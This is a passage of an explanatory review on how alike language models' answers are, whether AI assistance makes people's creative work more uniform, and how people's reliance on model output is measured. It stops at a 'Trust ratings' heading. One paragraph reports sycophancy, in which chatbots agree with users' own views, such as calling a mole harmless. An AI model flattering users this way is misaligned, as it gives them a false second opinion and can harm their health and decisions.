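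Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. One asks for creative uses of a common object such as a fork, one asks for a chain of up to 20 words in which each word suggests the next, and one asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. A journal published the study in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

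The main comparison used seven models from seven companies, so that similarities between models in the same family, such as two Llama models, couldn't inflate the result. The table gives the mean distance between two models' answers and between two people's, so lower numbers mean more similar answers.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
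| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. They scored slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on the word chains.

Some of the gap could come from phrasing, because an embedding model rates lists in the same format as similar. Wenger and Kenett checked this by keeping only the one-word uses. The distance between models' answers rose to 0.708 and the distance between people's rose to 0.850, which cut the gap from 0.28 to 0.14. Format may therefore account for about half of the gap on that test. The models' answers were also more alike than people's on the test with unrelated words, which has a fixed format.

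Changing the instructions increased variety only a little. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between their lists of uses from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the human figure. Even telling them to be bland and soulless raised it to 0.492. Making the choice of tokens more random also increased variety, but *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the answers soon turned into gibberish.

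The human participants worked online, so some may have used a chatbot, which would have made people's answers look more alike and understated the gap between people and models. Wenger and Kenett checked this against answers that earlier researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common, and found roughly similar variety. A more serious limitation is the age of the seven models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both now several generations old.

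*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared answers from 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, without using embeddings. Each of the 96 prompts asked for a single word, usually an example from a category ("Name a tree"), and each model normally answered each prompt eight times. The objection that different ideas can score 0.7 doesn't apply here, because two answers counted as the same only if the words matched, after allowing for plurals and spelling variants.

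"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of answers. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of answers were "serendipity".

The models weren't just picking common words, since "serendipity" ranked 113th in everyday frequency among the 122 words they gave. The single-word requirement doesn't explain the agreement either. When Parikh dropped it and read the first tree named in each reply, oak still led with 95%. The 87 models from major labs agreed slightly more than the whole group, so small or obscure models weren't responsible.

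Even when models don't give the most common answer, they tend to choose the same alternatives. Of the condiment answers that weren't ketchup, 91% were mustard. Parikh also asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, and 78% of their answers were durian or rambutan.

Psychologists had recorded the first example that US undergraduates gave for 20 of the categories in about 2004. The most common answer in each category made up, on average, 36% of the students' responses and 69% of the models'. For example, 31% of the students named oak first when asked for a tree. Since each student answered once and each model eight times, Parikh also compared them using only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

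The comparison isn't a matched experiment. The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first. A second difference has the opposite effect: American undergraduates are an unusually uniform group, so a broader sample of people would probably have given more varied answers. The students' uniformity shows in the one clear exception, the question about countries, where 66% of them named the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers, and their other answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

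Parikh also found that reasoning made answers more conventional. Of 25 models that allow users to switch reasoning off, 22 gave answers closer to those of the other models when it was on. In the Olmo 3 tests by Karouzos and colleagues, skipping the reasoning hardly changed variety, but those tests compared one model's answers with each other rather than with other models' answers. Both results can be true because a model can move toward the common answer without repeating itself much more.

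One-word answers show clearly that models share defaults. Parikh describes consulting three assistants as taking three samples from nearly the same distribution. But one-word answers provide no evidence about style or argument, and few people use chatbots for requests like naming a tree.

### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), which Wenger also co-wrote, started the argument over the trend. It compared 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model gave one answer to each of the 100 *Artificial Hivemind* requests and listed creative uses for ten objects. Patel and colleagues divided the releases into nine successive periods and measured the mean distance between models from different companies within each period.

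For creative uses, the distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the 100 requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that companies with many models weren't driving the result, the study repeated the calculation 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The trend was downward every time.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found instead that newer models repeat themselves more but differ more from each other, on most of the measures that changed. They studied five families of models whose weights anyone can download (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), taking one release from each family in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They collected at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 open-ended requests and compared them on 25 measures of meaning,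 vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. The distance between answers from different models changed on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them.

Embedding distance between models, the one measure the two studies share, also fell by 10% in Qiu and colleagues' data. The studies differ on how much that measure captures.

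An embedding of a whole answer mostly reflects its subject and general meaning. Two answers on saving money that both recommend a budget would score as similar even if they differed in every other detail. Qiu and colleagues therefore also matched answers sentence by sentence, using the same embedding model. The distance between models rose by 9.6% on that measure. Measures of shared wording moved the same way, but only by 1% to 3%.

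Eight people also rated 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Sentence matching had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.42 for whole-answer similarity. Whole-answer similarity had no significant correlation with ratings of form (how an answer is written and laid out). One pair scored 0.852 on embedding similarity, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

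This is a good reason to distrust a trend based only on whole-answer embeddings. But counting how many measures show divergence is also flawed, because it gives every measure the same weight. The largest increases in distance were in how models close their answers (169%), how they open them (85%) and how rich their vocabulary is (78%). A user who wants fresh ideas gains little from a different closing line. Sentence matching is the most relevant evidence of divergence, but it may partly reflect length, because the gap in length between models' answers grew by 31.5% and a long answer will contain sentences that have no counterpart in a short one.

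Repetition within models also affects the distance between them. For embeddings scaled to the same length, as cosine similarity in effect treats them, the average distance between models A and B breaks down exactly:

distance between A and B = (spread of A + spread of B)/2 + gap

A model's spread is the average distance between two of its own answers to a request. The gap between two models is the average distance between their answers minus their average spread. It equals half the squared distance between the models' average embeddings, so it measures how far apart their typical answers are. Among the 18 models that Qiu and colleagues compared, the average distance was 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, which leaves a gap of 0.075. More than half of the distance between models therefore came from variation within each model.

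If the spread falls from 0.12 to 0.10 while the gap stays at 0.075, the distance between models drops from 0.195 to 0.175, or about 10%, even though their typical answers are as far apart as before. A fall like the one Patel and colleagues found could therefore come from models repeating themselves more, rather than from their typical answers moving closer together. They can't separate these explanations because they took only one answer per model for each prompt. Either way, a group of people using different chatbots gets more similar answers. But the cause matters to a developer, who could widen one model's range of answers without knowing anything about its competitors.

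The same reasoning strengthens some of Qiu and colleagues' findings. When answers were compared by how common their words are, the distance between answers from the same model fell from 0.097 to 0.080, while the distance between answers from different models rose from 0.138 to 0.183. More repetition would normally lower the distance between models, so their vocabularies must really have moved apart.

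The steep fall on creative uses is harder to assess, because Qiu and colleagues ran no comparable test. Patel and colleagues treated each list of uses as one text and didn't control for its length. In Wenger and Kenett's experiment, with the same embedding model, changing the format of the lists moved the distance between models from 0.43 to 0.71. If newer models write longer or more uniform lists, that could explain part of the fall.

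The choice of models matters as well. Patel and colleagues included commercial models and went back to 2023, whereas Qiu and colleagues' trend covers only downloadable models, mostly small ones, from 2024 on. Parikh's results show how much the answer can depend on the company. Parikh scored each model by how unexpected its words were given everyone else's, so a low score means a conformist model. Across successive releases, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist. Claude did too until its fifth generation, when several models moved back toward less common answers. (Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit all eight times.)

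Across six major companies, newer models were somewhat more conformist, but the trend lost statistical significance when Parikh compared small models only with other small models and flagships only with other flagships. A study with many Gemini releases could therefore find convergence even if one with many recent Claude releases found none.

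## Whether people who use generative AI produce more similar work

Chatbots that give similar answers won't necessarily make their users' work similar. A writer can reject a suggestion, rewrite it or combine it with their own ideas, and two poets who start from the same suggestion may write very different poems. To test whether using AI makes people's work more similar, researchers ask some people to do a creative task with AI and others to do it without it, then compare how similar the works are within each group.

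### The first experiments

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

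Access to five ideas raised stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings (roughly, how publishable they were) by 9.0%. Most of the gain went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test. The ideas made little difference for the most creative writers.

Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity from 0 to 100 by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among unassisted stories, though a single very unusual story can widen a range. Doshi and Hauser call the result a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while readers get a narrower choice of stories.

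In that experiment, the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, instead tested a model that suggests the next words as people write. They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a model post-trained on human feedback. The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they asked for, and each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

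Padmakumar and He found that essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than essays written without a model, while essays written with GPT-3 showed no statistically significant increase in similarity. They also reduced each essay to its key points and grouped the near-duplicates. At one similarity threshold, 94% of the points were unique in the essays written without a model, 93% in the GPT-3 essays and 88% in the InstructGPT essays. The text that writers typed themselves was as varied with InstructGPT as without it, so the extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT supplied.

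This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's outputs, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because OpenAI built that version of InstructGPT on a newer base model than the GPT-3 in the experiment.

In 2024, Barrett Anderson, Jash Hemant Shah and Max Kreminski found a similar pattern in brainstorming. Individual ChatGPT users came up with more ideas, but different users' ideas were more alike. They attributed this to ChatGPT proposing similar ideas to different people, according to Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*

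AI can also make one group's writing more like another's. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions drew the Indian writers towards Western styles, so the two groups did not converge equally.

### How large the effect is

Experiments like these are small and use different tasks, so a meta-analysis, which pools many results, gives a better estimate. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, April 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, using a three-level model to account for the tendency of results from the same study to resemble each other. It found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity among people who used AI.

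The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as d = 0.334, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. If each work is scored on how closely it resembles the others in its group, and the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work will have a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

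That is much smaller than the earlier estimate in *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which found a loss of diversity of 0.863 on nearly the same scale, or about 73% in the example above. The earlier estimate came from only six experiments in four studies, with 1,017 participants, and its 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.40 to 1.33. The newer estimate falls just below that interval. It should get more weight because it is based on over three times as many experiments, and because early studies of a new effect often overestimate it.

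Publication bias could still inflate the pooled figure if researchers who find no effect are less likely to publish. De Rooij and Biskjaer conclude that such bias doesn't explain their result, which also held up in their other robustness checks. With only 19 studies, tests for publication bias are fairly weak and can't rule out some exaggeration, but they make it unlikely that bias accounts for the whole effect.

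How much generative AI increased similarity depended on the task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes four categories: open-ended divergent thinking (such as listing creative uses for a paperclip), generating ideas for a defined problem (such as improving public transportation), writing, and visual art. Similarity rose most when people generated ideas for a defined problem, and there was no strong evidence of differences among the other three categories. One explanation is that people rely more on a chatbot's suggestions when they need a workable solution.

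A d of 0.334 measures the rise in similarity relative to the usual variation between works, not the share of a group's ideas that disappeared. De Rooij and Biskjaer rightly argue that subtle effects can matter when millions of people use similar systems. But the average similarity between two AI-assisted stories is the same in a set of a hundred as in a set of a million, if people write them in the same way. The average across all stories can change with the share of people who use AI.

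### What happens as more people use AI

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a simple formula for this. They define collective diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, both works come from AI users with probability x², both come from people working alone with probability (1 − x)², and one comes from each group with probability 2x(1 − x). So

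D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_alone + x² · D_AI + 2x(1 − x) · D_between

D_alone is the average difference between works by two people who didn't use AI, D_AI is the average difference between works by two people who did, and D_between is the average difference between a work from each group.

Suppose D_alone is 0.60, D_AI is 0.40 and D_between is 0.65. Variety is 0.60 when nobody uses AI and rises to 0.61 when a fifth of people do, because AI users' works are unlike non-users' works. It then falls to 0.575 when half use AI and to 0.40 when everyone does. A study of a population with few AI users could therefore find no loss of variety, or even a gain, although full adoption would reduce variety by a third.

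Nguyen and colleagues measured these quantities in two tasks: proposing scientific hypotheses (for example, why the stars might be disappearing one by one) and writing stories of three to five sentences. They collected 50 works for each of four prompts per task, dividing the labour between person and AI in several ways. With a single AI model, variety generally fell as adoption rose. It fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer, which also improved quality most and took the least effort.

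When everyone got ideas from the AI but wrote the final text themselves, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text, variety was lower in both tasks.

The hypothesis result is one of the clearest exceptions to the general pattern. It is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, which found the largest effect when people generated ideas for a defined problem. Part of the reason may be that participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment could request new ideas at any time but still had to write the answer themselves, whereas participants in many chatbot experiments can paste in the model's answer.

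Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing works from separate groups, so nobody in the experiment chose whether to use AI. In practice, the people who choose to use it may already write more alike, or less alike, than those who don't. The formula also assumes that people who work alone keep writing the same way as adoption rises. If they read a lot of AI-assisted writing and begin to imitate it, D_alone would fall as well.

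### Copying, editing and rewards

Many early experiments allowed only one kind of help, such as a starting idea or a suggested next sentence. In ordinary use, people go back and forth with a chatbot, and they may have a reason to stand out. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested both conditions in two preregistered trials. In the first, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial had a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once but could otherwise use as they liked. Jo and Raghavan also offered half the participants bonuses for originality compared with other people, and the other half for technical quality.

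Most people with the chatbot asked it for a complete draft (91% in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial), and those drafts were very similar. Many of the stories began with "I woke up". Editing restored much of the variety, and on average the first drafts were 43% more alike than the final submissions on the embedding measures. But the final texts were still significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. These comparisons span seven embedding measures, two kinds of bonus and two trials, and they overlap too heavily to count as 28 separate tests.

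The first trial also suggests that AI can make stories more similar even after writers have decided what to write about. Participants spent up to five minutes planning before they could open the chatbot. Their final stories were about as varied in wording as those of people who wrote alone, but more similar in meaning and style.

In the pitch trial, AI users offered a bonus for originality wrote significantly more varied texts than those offered a bonus for quality, on six of the seven embedding measures. In the smaller story trial, most differences were in the same direction, but none was significant. In both trials, AI users' texts remained less varied than those of people writing alone. The AI users rewarded for originality narrowed the gap by copying less of the chatbot's text, but their work scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

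People tended to copy either a great deal or very little. In the story trial, the texts of those who copied little were generally as varied as unassisted ones. This was less true of the pitches, where copying was so common that even many "low" copiers kept a lot of AI text. Jo and Raghavan did not assign people to copy more or less, so these comparisons can't prove that copying caused the similarity. Someone with a strong idea of their own might write a distinctive story and also have little use for the chatbot's text. Copying is still a plausible cause, since Padmakumar and He had already traced the similarity to text that a model supplied.

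In these trials, people with more experience of AI tended to copy more.

### Does a better prompt keep essays different?

Inoshita and colleagues report both losses and gains in variety. They had GPT-5 mini revise each of 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US Electoral College, taken from a public collection, using three separate prompts. One prompt asked only for an improvement. Another asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and clearer links between paragraphs. The third allowed the model to rewrite the essay freely. GPT-5 then scored all the essays, along with 1,375 written entirely by AI, on features such as the depth of their arguments.

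All three prompts reduced the variance in how well the essays held together, by 68% to 78%. Variance in argument depth fell by 47% with the vague prompt and 52% with the free rewrite, but rose by 89% with the prompt that asked for a stronger argument. After revision, the essays also differed more in how many viewpoints they included and how well they integrated them, though only very slightly with the stronger-argument prompt. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not built into it.

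That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because they measured how much the essays' scores varied, not how much their contents did. The essays could all earn the same score for viewpoints whether they offered the same two objections to the Electoral College or each offered different ones. The smaller variation in cohesion is also partly an improvement, because the least cohesive essays improved the most. The least cohesive third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12.

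The students also played no part in the revisions. A student might have rejected some changes or asked for others, and Jo and Raghavan's results suggest that such editing restores a good deal of variety. The study shows that the prompt changes how a model revises a set of essays, but it didn't test whether students who write better prompts keep their own ideas.

### After people stop using AI

When people go back to working without AI, some of the similarity should remain if they have absorbed its habits, but it should disappear if AI only supplied similar text. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that some remains, but they call the evidence preliminary, and only a few studies have tested this.

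Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students. Each day, the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and solved a product-design problem. Everyone worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 students used ChatGPT and the other 30 continued alone. All of them worked without it on the seventh day and took a follow-up test on day 30. The same researchers published *Creative Scar without Generative AI*, on the same question, in a journal in 2026.

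ChatGPT users did better on most measures of creativity while they had access to it, but the advantage was gone on day 7. The average similarity between students' lists was about 0.13 higher in the ChatGPT group than in the other group during the five days of use, 0.03 higher on day 7, and 0.06 higher on day 30. On the design problem, the gap was 0.02 on day 7, and there was no day-30 test.

Liu and colleagues describe the remaining gap as a "fraught, continuing effect", which is too strong for these numbers. The gap doubled between day 7 and day 30, which is odd because students had no further ChatGPT sessions in the experiment between those days. The tasks differed from day to day, and some objects may produce larger gaps than others. On a separate measure, the two groups' answers on day 7 covered equally large areas on a map of meaning.

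The statistics are also less reliable than they look. Jo and Raghavan point out that similarity scores within a group aren't independent, because each person's work affects everyone else's score. An ordinary t-test assumes independence, so it makes a difference look more certain than it is. Liu and colleagues seem to have used ordinary t-tests, as Padmakumar and He did for some of their results. Liu and colleagues also ran their day-30 test as a survey rather than a laboratory session, so some students may have used ChatGPT. They report that the groups were equally creative on that day, but one of their tables lists a significant advantage in novelty for the former ChatGPT users.

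A lasting effect is still plausible, because psychologists have long known that seeing examples can keep people's later ideas close to those examples, an effect called fixation. But a convincing test would need far more people, the same objects at every stage and a way to make sure nobody used AI at the end.

### Changes outside the laboratory

Researchers know who used AI in an experiment because they provided it, but elsewhere they usually have to infer its use from the date of a work or the wording of a text. The meta-analysis included some studies that relied on dates, comparing essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. According to Dolan, these studies showed a small but significant loss of variety.

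Comparing writing from before and after language models became common is a crude way to measure their effect, because other things change at the same time. For example, a study by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* links the spread of language models to less varied writing in local news, scientific preprints and Reddit posts. But Reddit also lost several popular third-party apps in 2023, which may have changed who was posting, and local newspapers have been cutting staff for years.

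Evidence about scientists is mixed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed papers from three large preprint repositories and found that scientists who use language models draw on a more diverse range of earlier work. Yan and Ni, in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, found no such broadening and suggest that AI-assisted papers may combine knowledge from a narrower set of sources. Both studies concern what scientists read and cite, so neither directly measures whether their papers are becoming more alike.

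Papers also don't usually record whether their authors used a chatbot. Researchers who infer it from telltale wording will miss authors who edit carefully, and scientists who took up chatbots early may already have differed from their colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) links AI tools in general, including older kinds, to a narrower range of research in the natural sciences, so any narrowing of topics since 2022 could be due to software for analysing data rather than software for writing.

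The strongest field evidence comes from US college admissions. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*. The later essays used more varied words but less varied ideas. Essays became more similar to one another in overall meaning, and so did the sentences within a single essay.

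Raters nonetheless judged the later essays more creative. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the essays' varied vocabulary, which outweighed the loss of varied ideas even when raters considered many essays together. An admissions officer who reads hundreds of statements might therefore not notice that the ideas have become less varied. In the short stories Jo and Raghavan studied, people's editing likewise restored the variety of wording but not of meaning. The Olmo 3 models' stories also became more varied in wording as their ideas converged. Padmakumar and He, working with an older model, had found that both wording and ideas became less varied.

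The date of an essay doesn't show whether its author used AI, so Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, some of them with applicants from the admissions data. Using AI again produced more varied words and less varied ideas. The experiments make AI a credible cause of at least part of the change in admissions essays, but they don't show how much. Another possible cause is the US Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling, which ended race-conscious admissions but allowed colleges to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. The ruling may have pushed many applicants towards the same subjects. Moon and colleagues found the largest changes among applicants from minority groups, as one would expect if the ruling mattered, but also if those applicants used AI more. Records of which applicants used AI, and for what, would help separate the two explanations.

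## How people decide to accept a model's output, and how reliance is measured

How much of a chatbot's text people keep affects both how similar their work becomes and how many of the chatbot's mistakes end up in it. Before using an answer, a careful person would form their own view, look for signs that the answer is reliable, decide whether to check it, and then accept, edit or reject it. People often skip some of these steps, sometimes for good reasons.

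### Judging an answer by its appearance

Someone who has already worked out that 196 has nine divisors will notice if a chatbot's answer is eight, but someone who asks the chatbot first has to do the calculation anyway or judge the answer by how it looks. Ibrahim and colleagues say reliance depends on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose.

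People's own views help them judge a model's answer only if those views are informed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave people multiple-choice questions that were mostly too hard for them, along with a model's answer and explanation. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

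Steyvers and colleagues mainly studied whether people could tell from a model's explanation if its answer was right. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so the models' wording left out useful information. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Openings such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. The study used older models, including GPT-3.5, so the percentages may differ for current ones.

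In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants treated inconsistent answers as a warning and looked for sources to verify details. Both habits are sensible, but a model can repeat the same falsehood consistently, and a citation is little use as a check unless someone opens it. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the links.

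*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Chatbots add to this problem because they tend to agree with users. Preference training can strengthen this tendency, which is called sycophancy. If someone tells a chatbot that a mole on their arm is probably harmless and it agrees, they may take this as a second opinion even though it only repeats their own.

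Language models also do more kinds of tasks than older decision aids. People who used a program only to screen loan applications could learn how often it failed. But a chatbot that has just written good code may give bad legal advice in the same confident tone, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that people are poor at predicting a model's performance in one field from its success in another.

### The cost of checking

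In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it without checking. People weigh the effort of each option against its likely benefit, though not always consciously.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong exits in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. This fits the theory, but larger mazes are also harder to check correctly, so some people may have checked and missed the error. Another experiment avoided that problem by varying the reward instead of the maze size. Each of 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of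 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, which is hard to explain if overreliance is purely automatic.

The argument can take the form of a simple inequality. Checking is worthwhile if

p · d · L > c

Checking an answer is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the probability that a check would find the error, L is the time lost to an undetected error, and c is the time a check takes. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each undetected error wastes two hours. If 20% of answers are wrong, a check saves 19 minutes on average, well over the five it takes. If 2% are wrong, it saves only about two minutes, so a sensible person stops checking.

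Suppose two people each receive 1,000 answers from a model. The first person's model makes 200 errors, and she checks every answer but misses 40 of them. The second person's model is better and makes only 20 errors, but he checks nothing and accepts them all. The better model halves the number of accepted errors while raising the share of errors accepted from 20% to 100%. The rate of overreliance can therefore rise while harm falls, at least if all errors are equally harmful. The calculation changes if an error could kill a patient. It can also mislead when someone else bears the loss, as a client does when a lawyer skips the check.

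### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The best current models occasionally get simple questions wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average success rate was 86%.

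These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. A model that fails a question tends to fail it again, so models get all 16 tries right more often than the roughly 61% expected if each try had an independent 3% chance of error. But failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, so a person who first tests a chatbot on a similar question learns little about whether it will answer their actual question correctly.

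An AI judge also found that in about 40% of failures the answer was nearly right, either off by one or wrong in a single element. A second judge put this at 32%. Most wrong answers expressed no doubt. The first judge found hedging in 39% of failures by Anthropic's models, 14% by Google's and 7% by OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so it isn't clear how well hedging warns of an error.

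Personal experience doesn't help much either. If 2% of answers are wrong, more than a third of people will see no errors in their first 50 answers, even if they check every one perfectly. They could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

About three-quarters of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* involved misreading an image, and people are relatively good at reading images. Someone who looked at the image would usually spot the error within a minute, but such errors can be hard to catch simply because nobody has a reason to look.

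Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable model's mistakes are more convincing, in reply to the objection that overreliance will fade as AI improves. People may still accept fewer mistakes in total from a more capable model, even if they catch a smaller share of them.

### Measuring influence and acceptance

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

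Suppose a person values a house at $300,000, a model suggests $400,000, and the person settles on $375,000. The weight of advice is 0.75 because the person moved three-quarters of the way toward the model's estimate. (The measure is undefined if the model's estimate equals the person's initial one.) The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the person, not whether it improved the estimate. If the house is worth $390,000, the advice cut the person's error from $90,000 to $15,000, but if it is worth $310,000, the advice raised the error from $10,000 to $65,000.

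When people choose between fixed answers, the most direct measure of overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that they accept. Some of this agreement is chance, because a person who guesses will pick the AI's wrong answer 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. This is one reason Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits. The measure also counts people who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

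Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer first, then showing the AI's advice and letting the person revise. They calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

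They leave out cases in which the person and the model were both right or both wrong, since an answer that already matched the advice can't show which one the person relied on.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, and changes an answer only when the AI disagrees.

| Before the advice | Cases | Person right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 65 |
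| Only the AI right | 20 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 |
| Neither right | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

Relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The person overrelied on the advice six times, giving up a right answer for a wrong one each time. The advice also corrected 15 mistakes, so the person still finished with 84 right answers instead of 75.

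Other common measures give different figures for the same 100 cases. The person's final answer matched the AI's in 91 of them, a share that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. The person switched to the AI's answer in 21 of the 30 disagreements, a switch fraction of 70%. The person also gave 11 of the AI's 15 wrong answers as final answers, an acceptance rate of 73%, but in five of those 11 cases the person had already chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's.

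The AI alone would have scored 85. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person and AI together do better than either would alone, so a score of 84 is two answers short. Someone who always followed the AI would score 85 despite having a relative self-reliance of zero. To beat the AI while still correcting 15 mistakes, the person would need to keep their own answer in six of the ten cases instead of four.

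*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers should separate how often people follow advice from how well they distinguish good advice from bad. If the person in the example had switched in the same number of disagreements, chosen at random, the average score would have been 82. The person actually scored 84, which shows only a slight ability to spot bad advice.

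Researchers define appropriate reliance and overreliance inconsistently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes for classifying reliance. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is appropriate reliance in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, so rates of overreliance from different studies may not be comparable.

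The two-step method also changes the behavior it measures. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. People often skip that step in ordinary use, and requiring it is a known way to reduce overreliance, called cognitive forcing. The ratios may therefore make people look more independent than they usually are.

Experimenters also need the AI to make enough errors to measure how people respond to them. If advice were wrong 2% of the time, more than half of the participants in a 30-question experiment would never see an error. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate overall. They chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them. Results from AI that is often wrong may therefore be weak evidence of how people treat AI that is almost always right.

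### Trust ratings

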